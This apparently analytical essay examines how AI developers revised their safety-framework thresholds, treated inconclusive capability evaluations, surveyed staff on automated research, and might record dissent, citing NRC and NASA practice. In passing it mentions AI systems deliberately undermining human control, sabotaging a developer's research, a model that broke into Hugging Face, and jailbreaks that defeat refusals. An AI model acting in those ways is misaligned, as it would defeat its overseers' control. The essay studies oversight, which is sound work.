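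| Developer and date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Model near release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 15, 2024 | Ability to self-replicate leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Loosened | The abilities first described don't need ASL-3 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| Same | New threshold for speeding up AI development | Tightened | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess it | Same |
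| Same | Full reassessment after six months of improvements, up from three | Loosened | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Same |
| Anthropic, March 31, 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Tightened | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| Anthropic, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security stops covering sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Insiders add little to the relevant risks | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
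| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | Promise to contain risk whatever rivals do comes to an end | Loosened | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Mythos, which Anthropic held back until June |
| Same | Threshold for automating entry-level research disappears | Loosened | Part of a "comprehensive rewrite" | Same |
| Anthropic, May 26, 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold requires more help from the model but less damage | Mixed | To track the threat better | Same |
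| Anthropic, July 8, 2026 | Research threshold requires AI progress as a whole to speed up | Mixed | To capture the start of dramatic self-improvement | The July models that METR later reviewed |
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | Persuasion leaves the framework | Loosened | It doesn't meet the criteria for severe harm | o3, the next day |
| Same | Critical cyber threshold covers "many" hardened systems, not all software | Tightened | None specific to this change | Same |
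| Same | Safeguards may fall if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Loosened | OpenAI's safeguards would then achieve less | Same |
| Same | Outside audits of test results give way to outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted | Loosened | None in the change log | Same |
| OpenAI, August 18, 2026 | Monitoring becomes mandatory in training the most capable models | Tightened | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities | Astra |
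| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | New levels for deceptive alignment | Tightened | AI systems might deliberately undermine human control | Gemini 2.0 models, the same month |
| Same | Protections become recommendations to the industry, and DeepMind's own adoption may depend on others | Loosened | Some protections work only if everyone adopts them | Same |

A company's own list of changes is a poor substitute for comparing the texts. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results, and that it would test versions of each model fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. In version 2, OpenAI promises to work with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available. It mentions fine-tuning for cases where it plans to release a model's weights. The change log includes neither retreat,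 and describes the new approach to drawing out a model's abilities as "more detail". OpenAI introduced the log as a list of key changes, so it didn't claim the log was complete.

The log also omits a change that made a threshold easier to cross. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only for many hardened, real-world critical systems. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it said the model could do this across many well-protected systems. Astra might not have met that part of the 2023 definition, although under both versions a model can also qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out new attack strategies by itself. A company that only wanted to escape its commitments would be unlikely to have made this change.

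In biology, some of the changes went the other way. In 2023, enabling an expert to develop a new biological threat was enough for a High rating. In version 2, OpenAI kept this criterion only at Critical, and only for highly dangerous threats. Comparing each model with the tools of 2021, rather than with the previous generation of models, does at least stop the standard from drifting as models improve.

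OpenAI's procedures used to include something close to a reversal test. Under the 2023 framework, any team proposing a change had to summarise the evidence for it "and evidence against". Version 2 has no such requirement; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation.

### The insiders of May 2025

Before May 14, 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a capable government. That day, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Greenblatt and Cotton-Barratt's earlier dispute was about whether a company should make such a change just before a launch. Anthropic's changelog gives one reason for each of two dangers.

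The first danger was that a model might help amateurs make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic argued that this threat depends on many people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating a model's refusals generally, was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the model, so they had little effect on the risk. The argument is reasonable, although one thief could supply many people by posting the weights online.

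The second danger was that a model able to automate research might sabotage the company's work from the inside. Anthropic pointed out that such sabotage generally requires no theft. But that is also a reason to drop protection against outside thieves, and Anthropic kept that protection.

Neither argument relies on anything Anthropic learned in May. The company had already clarified in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and could have made both arguments then. Its explanation therefore covers the substance of the change but not the timing. Nobody outside the company can answer the question in the reversal test: if a late analysis had shown insiders to be more dangerous than Anthropic thought, would it have widened the standard and held Claude Opus 4 back until the wider standard was met?

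Some later evidence supports the stated reason. In its current recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access, but only once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. This is consistent with a belief that insiders pose a greater risk as models become more powerful. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

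The eight-day gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If a company releases a model every two months, about 23% of dates fall within the two weeks before a release, and many innocent changes will seem badly timed. But this change altered the standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time, which is harder to explain as a coincidence.

### A threshold with five wordings

Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI research in at least five ways since October 2024. The first version covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, the company split it into a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

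Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the higher threshold, which it defined as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The company revised the definition in April and again in July. It called the April edits "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the edit to this definition included some substantive changes.

The entry-level threshold mattered because it would have given an earlier warning. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 and argue in writing that the model's possible misalignment posed no unacceptable risk. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", which fairly describes the threshold it had just removed. Version 3.0 also has a threshold for models in a position to commit serious sabotage, which makes the loss smaller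 than it seems. To reach that threshold, a model needs extensive access to sensitive systems but only a moderate capacity for independent action.

The July revision settled a question that had come up in discussion. Suppose AI normally improves by 10 points a year on some index, but shortages of computing power would now cut this to 5. AI research tools bring it back up to 10. The tools have doubled what the rate would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue at the same pace. Under the February wording, staff could have argued for either answer, since tools that double a slow rate might also have doubled the faster rate of 2018–2024.

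The threshold also excludes a doubling that comes almost entirely from extra computing power, so the company can carry on in both awkward cases. But a company determined never to cross the threshold would have left out the words "or expect" and required more than a plausible link to automation.

Anthropic made the novel-weapons threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, it covered models that could "significantly help" teams make weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model must be able to replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that greatly helped such a team without replacing the specialist could therefore have met the old definition but not the new one.

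The company said it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern", a reason that could justify almost any edit. It was holding back Mythos at the time. Judging Mythos under each wording would show whether the change affected the result, and a developer can make this comparison whenever it changes a definition while it has a new model to assess.

By contrast, the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4. A motivated developer would rewrite mainly the definitions that its models were approaching, but an honest one might well do the same, because hard cases expose unclear wording.

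### OpenAI's late rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so by August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced a rewrite of the framework eleven days later.

OpenAI judged Astra under its old rules and reached the less convenient conclusion, though it had already started rewriting them. Starting the rewrite with a model at the threshold looks bad, but a company trying to avoid that conclusion would have finished the new rules first. The changes OpenAI has announced since are also stricter. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol, and that it had not been monitoring the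 model that broke into Hugging Face.

The delay still mattered because version 2 sets out detailed safeguards only for High models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the promised halt at the Critical level was meant to give the company time to work out further protections. OpenAI therefore had to settle what the Critical standard required while Astra was waiting for it, when the temptation to set it low is greatest. Once version 3 exists, outsiders can check it by asking whether Astra would still count as Critical under it.

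### Counting the changes

A sign test is a simple way to check whether a developer's policy changes lean in one direction. Suppose a developer has made eight changes, and honest changes are equally likely to tighten or loosen the policy. Of the 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences, eight contain exactly seven loosenings and one contains eight, so the chance of seven or more is 9/256, or about 3.5%. An outsider who found seven or more loosenings would have some reason to suspect bias.

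The table is much less lopsided. Excluding the two mixed changes, nine of the remaining 14 loosened a framework. Honest developers would loosen at least nine of 14 about 21% of the time.

Even a lopsided count may not indicate bias, because honest changes may not go each way equally often. If early commitments were unrealistic, as Karnofsky argues, honest corrections should mostly loosen them. If honest changes loosen a policy three times in four, at least seven out of eight will do so about 37% of the time. If motivated developers loosen nine times in ten, they will produce such a record about 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of bias is then about 2.2, compared with 23 if honest changes went each way equally often. The strength of the evidence for bias therefore depends on how strict the first rules were.

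The result also depends heavily on which changes the person counting includes, even if they code each one correctly. Someone could add four more of OpenAI's loosenings from April 2025: the narrower biology threshold, the weaker promise about fine-tuned tests, the lower priority for safety drills, and the move of nuclear risks to a category without thresholds. That makes 13 loosenings out of 18 changes, a count that high would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Someone else could instead add four new duties. Anthropic began writing reports on capabilities and safeguards in 2024, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews in April 2026, and began requiring itself to disclose redactions in July. OpenAI added its own safeguards reports. With these included, loosenings make up nine of the 18 changes, an even split.

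The changes are not independent either, so treating each of the 16 rows as a separate piece of evidence exaggerates how much evidence there is. The rows come from only nine policy updates or announcements, and one decision can alter several rules. Developers also copy one another. OpenAI acknowledges in version 2 that its reports parallel Anthropic's and that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria.

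A count also gives every change equal weight, so a new reporting duty cancels out the end of a promise to pause, and it misses what the changes have in common. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in that order, made their protections depend more on what rivals do. This could mean that the argument for the change is good, or that all three companies were under the same pressure.

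### Anthropic's rule for missed goals

Anthropic has set a consistency test for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of public goals for improving its protections. The goals may change as the company learns more, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The purpose is to force the company to do work that may conflict with its commercial priorities.

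The policy also gives outsiders some ways to check. Anthropic promises to keep past roadmaps on the same web page as the current one, and its Risk Reports must discuss any changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. Readers can therefore check whether each dropped or softened goal was close to its deadline, whether Anthropic was likely to miss it, and when the company first gave its reason for the change. Anthropic's removal of its internal red-teaming goal in October 2026 passes this test easily, since staff had already completed the goal. The policy says Anthropic will set new goals when it achieves old ones, so readers can also check whether the replacement is as demanding.

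The word "simply" leaves room for evasion, because a company that misses a goal can usually find a second reason for changing it. The rule also covers only the roadmap. For the capability thresholds, Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it hasn't promised to avoid raising a threshold because a model is about to cross it.

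## Which way do inconclusive results count?

A developer can keep the same test, cut-off and wording from one release to the next and still change the outcome by changing how it treats inconclusive results. Under a cautious default, a model counts as over the line unless the developer shows that it lacks the dangerous ability. Under a permissive default, a model counts as under the line unless somebody shows that it has the ability. An inconclusive result shows neither, so the outcome depends on the default.

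In the earlier example of 100 tasks and a cut-off of 60, the margin of error was about ten points either way. Staff can rule the ability out if the model scores 49 or lower, since ten more points would still leave it short of 60. They can conclude that the model has the ability if it scores 70 or higher. Scores from 50 to 69 are inconclusive. A model that scores 57 therefore counts as having the ability under the cautious default but not under the permissive one, even though its answers and the cut-off are the same in both cases.

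Both defaults produce errors. If a model's true pass rate is 63%, the permissive default wrongly clears it about 91% of the time and the cautious default less than 1% of the time. But if the true rate is 55%, the cautious default imposes needless safeguards about 87% of the time, while the permissive default almost never does.

The better choice depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the line, the developer should treat it as over when

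*p* × cost of wrongly clearing the model > (1 − *p*) × cost of needless safeguards.

If wrongly clearing the model would do 20 times as much harm as needless safeguards, the developer should act once *p*, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the two errors would be equally harmful, it should wait until *p* exceeds 50%. Using different defaults for different thresholds isn't suspicious in itself, since a developer may reasonably want more evidence before a pause of several years than before switching on a filter. It is suspicious to choose the default after seeing the result.

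A default can also shift during an argument without anyone announcing it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because they feared the cold would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. Their data were inconclusive. The worst leak of hot gas past the seals had come on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, but a launch at 75°F had also leaked. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that people at such meetings normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it wasn't. This change in the burden of proof happened before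 the launch and didn't depend on how the flight ended.

### Designating a model as a precaution

Under the cautious default, a developer treats a model as over a threshold if it cannot rule that out, which is known as a precautionary designation. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had this default, requiring stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one.

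Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed them, because it couldn't rule out that it did. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

One trial shows how the default mattered. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the internet group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The model had therefore multiplied the score by about 2.5, and Anthropic's threshold was 2.8. Taking the margin at face value, and treating the 25% as exact,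 the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, so even the top of its range was only about 2.1. On this trial alone, the cautious default would clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, and the permissive default would clear both. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections. (Every participant with Opus 4 still made critical mistakes, which is evidence on the other side.)

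The precaution required Anthropic to run classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers as they pass. These used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate work. Anthropic also had to vet organisations that needed exemptions, pay people who found ways round the filters, and maintain more than 100 security controls. But after its previous launch, Anthropic had already decided to take this precaution, partly to practise before the protections became necessary, and it reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. That makes the decision a smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model would have been.

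OpenAI did something similar in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The designation committed the company to its High safeguards for cybersecurity. It also led to the dispute over whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment too. OpenAI could have avoided that dispute by rating the model below High. So a developer can be cautious about the designation and less cautious about what follows from it.

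OpenAI applied the cautious default at a higher level with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, and on September 1 it concluded that the model was Critical. In the meantime, it slowed its work on Astra and paid for tighter security and monitoring. Under a permissive default, it could have carried on as before for those 25 days with a model it later judged Critical.

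OpenAI settled the question about Astra in less than a month. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after its precaution in May 2025. A company can therefore become comfortable leaving a question open after a precautionary designation, especially if the safeguards are affordable and it gets credit for caution.

These decisions are some evidence of good faith, since each company could have saved itself trouble by interpreting the same results the other way. But the safeguards were feasible in all three cases, so we can infer little from these decisions about which default the companies would choose if caution meant stopping for years.

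### Mixed results in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again with ASL-3 protections. The company decided that the model had not crossed the next threshold for either weapons or automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, repeated an earlier warning that confidently ruling out these thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

The weapons threshold concerned substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out mark on all six of a set of short computational biology tasks. If a model scores below a rule-out mark, the developer feels able to conclude that it lacks the ability, so passing the mark removes that assurance.

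Twenty molecular biologists with doctorates wrote reports on novel laboratory work, and those who used a Claude model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had pre-registered that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. Experts did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the company concluded that the model couldn't yet enable people to develop novel biological threats. Requiring both conditions put the burden of proof on claims of danger. That rule is permissive, although choosing it in advance was better than choosing it afterwards.

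In another trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders checked them for up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had previously registered an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the cutoff to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the problems people have when they follow written instructions in a laboratory. The change makes it easier to rule a model out as a risk. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change didn't affect this result, but a future model that averaged three would count as a warning sign only under the old cutoff. Anthropic published both cutoffs, so readers can check this.

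Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold for weapons, though it conceded "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out". In May 2025, when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4, it announced that it couldn't rule out the lower threshold. The evidence may have been stronger this time, but the company resolved its doubt in the other direction.

### Sixteen members of staff

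To cross the research threshold, a model had to be able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the tests for them to rule this out. It scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, above the rule-out mark of 0.6. In another test, it sped up low-level computer code 427-fold, above the mark of 300, which represented 40 hours of expert work. It did this with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the speedup was more than twice what it achieved with the standard scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that ordinary tooling was holding back the model's abilities.

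None of these scores shows that the model could replace a junior researcher, who also has to manage vague projects over several weeks. They only removed the easy reasons for concluding that it couldn't. Under the cautious default, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as over the threshold until it found better reasons to conclude otherwise. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own technical staff.

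Sixteen people answered Anthropic's question about whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the latter five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

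The company had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would matter. It wrote that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of its work. This default is permissive because many employees had to say the model had the ability before it would count as over the threshold. Five out of sixteen might have been too few even if nobody had contacted those five. A company using the cautious default would have asked whether nearly everyone could confidently say no.

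Anthropic had also changed whom it asked. For the previous model, it surveyed 18 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and none of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level role (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025). This time it included people from general research and maintenance, reasoning that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It also acknowledged that people who have used a model only a little may not know what it can do. Both points are reasonable, but the change makes the two surveys hard to compare. The new group's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity were lower than in earlier surveys, with a median of 100%.

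Anthropic described the case for ruling out the threshold for Opus 4.6 as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed the model in a "gray zone". It also took the steps that crossing the threshold would have required. The model already had ASL-3 security, and the company had prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic had promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on increasingly subjective judgments. Taking the precautions anyway is probably the best response to inconclusive evidence, because a developer that takes them either way has less to gain from a favourable finding.

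METR (2026) reviewed that sabotage report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### What METR found in the survey

Anthropic used the survey again later that month in its first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. Version 3 no longer had the entry-level threshold, so Anthropic now had to judge whether the model could fully automate research. The survey should have been more than enough, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.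 It left the five original answers out of its summary of the survey but referred readers to the system card.

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report between March and late April, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. It wrote one review of the text as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR (2026) advises readers to use the first, in which it objected that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one.

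METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but it doesn't make the answer a no. METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic had applied the permissive default to this one employee, counting them as reassured because nobody had established that they were worried.

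A more serious weakness of the questionnaire was its lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3, and Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in". The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The question was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" in the Risk Report, which made the staff seem to have ruled out slightly more than they had.

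METR doubted that employees can judge such things accurately in any case. In its own randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. This suggests that sixteen impressions from Anthropic's staff are a poor substitute for a measurement, but not that the staff underestimated Opus 4.6, since the programmers in the trial overestimated the AI.

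METR's further objection was that AI might greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example if models ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction. Better survey questions would not fix this problem, because showing that a model can't do all of the research is not enough to show that the risk is low. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

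It nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. If it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than it supports the way Anthropic reached it. The months of uneventful use came after the model's release in February, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found this information meaningful but insufficient without outside evidence.

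### Checking only the alarming answers

Suppose all sixteen employees had thought there was a 49% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All of them would have had to choose "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported truthfully that none believed the model met the threshold. A 50% cutoff makes sense only if wrongly clearing a model is about as bad as applying needless safeguards. If it is 20 times as bad, the developer should apply safeguards once the probability reaches about 5%. Estimates of 10% from every employee would then be enough to justify safeguards, but the survey would have recorded those as "unlikely" too.

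A separate problem is that Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given alarming answers, which METR describes as selective. Suppose each of the eleven reassuring answers independently had a one in ten chance of being mistaken, meaning that the employee would have switched to "likely" after a similar conversation. On average, 1.1 of the eleven would be wrong, and the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. Even if every conversation was fair, the follow-up would correct mistakes that made the model look too capable and miss those that made it look too weak.

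This resembles the team that rechecked 62 passes and ignored the 38 failures, but the effect here was probably smaller. Correcting one more answer would have changed the result from none of sixteen to one of sixteen, and Anthropic was looking for many. Under the permissive default, the selective follow-up changed the reported result more than the decision. It would have mattered a good deal under the cautious default, because even one well-informed employee who thought the model could already do the job would be a reason not to rule out that capability.

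The follow-up may have been innocent, since checking surprising answers is normal in survey work. If someone writes that a model could replace a junior colleague and also that it couldn't manage a week's work with help, a careful researcher will ask what they meant. METR rated the follow-up a minor issue. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, but saw no reason to expect strong pressure here. However, it had seen only Anthropic's summaries, not the messages themselves.

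Anthropic's openness also counts in its favour. It published the original split of answers and disclosed that it had contacted all five people. METR knew about the unanswered question because Anthropic had told it. A company trying to hide disagreement could have reported only the final count.

But a search for inconsistencies doesn't fully explain whom Anthropic contacted. It approached all five, though only "several" of them had given conflicting answers. Some of the eleven may have given conflicting answers too. Estimates of the productivity gain ran as high as 700%, and if the person who gave that figure also thought replacement unlikely, the combination was worth asking about. Both an honest team that expected a no and a motivated one could easily overlook this, so the choice of whom to contact is weak evidence about motive. Anthropic could have avoided the problem without much effort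 by deciding before the survey to contact all sixteen, or to contact anyone whose answers conflicted, whether or not they thought replacement likely.

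## Is disagreement recorded, and does it change anything?

Anthropic surveyed sixteen employees about Claude Opus 4.6 and disclosed that five had at first given alarming answers. Companies present most threshold judgments to the public without such detail, as the view of the whole company. A dissent record would show who disagreed and how the company responded.

Informed people should disagree about close cases. Suppose a model is near enough to a threshold that each of ten expert reviewers has a 30% chance of concluding that it has crossed. If they judge independently, all ten will conclude that it hasn't less than 3% of the time. If the model is far below the threshold and that chance is only 3%, all ten will agree that it hasn't crossed about 74% of the time. Unanimity is therefore much more surprising when the case is close. Real reviewers see the same data and talk to each other, so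 honest agreement is more common than in this calculation. But a company that calls a judgment difficult and reports no dissent should be able to explain why there was none.

A written objection is also useful because people can check it against later events. Suppose staff objected to 10 of a developer's last 30 clearances, and later evidence shows that five of those ten models were over the threshold, compared with one of the other 20. A model that staff object to then has about a 50% chance of being over the threshold. Under the earlier assumption that wrongly clearing a model is much worse than adding unneeded safeguards, a 5% chance was enough to justify safeguards, so the developer should have treated all ten models as over the threshold.

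The record has to include the objections that turned out to be wrong. People remember Roger Boisjoly's warning about Challenger because the shuttle broke apart, but warnings before successful flights are easier to forget. The objections also have to be specific enough to check, such as "novices using this model would pass the laboratory study" rather than "this model worries me".

### How a nuclear regulator reviews dissent

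The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree with it. The non-concurrence process covers drafts still under review. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. In a staff directive, NRC (2023) set out the steps:

1. The employee describes the agency's position, her own view, the consequences if the agency doesn't adopt it, and the alternatives. She can suggest people for the review panel.
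2. A programme manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
3. A panel forms, normally with three members, including one from the employee's list. The chair can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. The panel should, where possible, exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates them and writes a report. It should ignore her qualifications and her possible motives.
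5. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, makes the decision and explains it in writing. The panel's recommendations aren't binding.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.

The NRC doesn't accept completely anonymous opinions under this procedure, but a manager can file one for an employee who wants to conceal her name. The agency keeps the case file for 30 years. It includes the original objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. The employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name, but managers decide what to release.

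The rule about motives would be useful in AI. If a tester objects that five of the 62 passes should not have become failures, reviewers can look at the five answers without asking whether she resents her manager.

NRC's old procedure would have been too slow for most AI releases, since its target was 135 business days, or about six months. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target is now 11 to 21 business days. NRC ranks each case by its importance to safety, checks whether the same issue has already been dealt with, and frees the assigned staff from other work. In two trials of the faster non-concurrence process, cases took an average of 7.5 business days. A developer could fit a review of that length between its tests and a release. But somebody has to rate an objection's importance before anyone has examined it fully, and a motivated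 manager would be tempted to rate it low.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven crew members. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers had asked for images of the damage but did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that it had expected to find NASA's safety organisation deeply involved at every level of shuttle management, but did not. In NASA's view, "there were no safety-of-flight issues".

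NASA later adopted a formal process for dissent. According to training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a dissenting opinion. Anyone who thinks a disagreement is important enough for the next level of management has a responsibility to tell the decision-maker so.

Under NASA's project-management rules, the two sides then write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, which records its decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The two sides try to settle the matter before sending it up. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* points out that even a failed attempt gives the senior manager a clearer account of the issue. In 2020, NASA renamed the process "Formal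 Dissent" and added a faster route to the top of the agency.

The joint account would suit a threshold judgment particularly well. In the earlier example, both sides could agree that staff first counted 62 passes, rechecked only those, and changed five. The senior manager would then have to decide whether that was a fair way to mark the test, and could not easily claim later that nobody had raised the question.

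### Did dissent change decisions, and did dissenters suffer?

Neither agency's record is enough to answer the first question well. Between 2004 and 2014, staff filed 28 differing professional opinions at NRC, and managers issued 24 decisions. NRC (2014) did not report how many of these decisions favored the dissenter. All nine filers who answered a survey said that management had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. But the agency surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, which left out anyone who had resigned over the experience.

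*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The tracking data could confirm only the complaints about delay, because it contained nothing relevant to the others. The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the number of filings was not a measure of success, since it could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They thought NRC should keep the procedures even if dissent never changed a decision, because staff deserved a formal hearing. NASA and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which Harrison used for comparison, measured their systems only through surveys.

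A count of overturned decisions would also miss some objections that succeeded. If a manager accepts an objection early, the employee may withdraw it, and the NRC then keeps the file internal. Most disagreements end in conversations that nobody has to write down. The formal cases are therefore mostly ones where managers resisted, so dissenters could lose nearly all of them even in an agency that listened well.

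There is more evidence on whether dissenters suffered, but it is mixed. In NRC's 2014 figures, six of the nine filers had received awards. Among all staff, 15% said they would be unwilling to file, 18% thought filing could harm their careers, and 46% weren't sure. By 2015, only 64% of staff believed people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, and 20% had heard of someone suffering a negative reaction within the past year. The 2015 figures come from an internal study that Lochbaum obtained and published in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the agency.

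The study also found apparently five reports of reprisal in three years. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions, every respondent reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum concedes there may have been only one. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* described the study as "not a consensus product", although the agency acted on seven of the nine recommendations. The safest conclusion is that many staff feared retaliation but nobody established how often it happened. Fear alone makes a record less complete, because people who expect punishment are less likely to object.

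### What AI developers offer their staff

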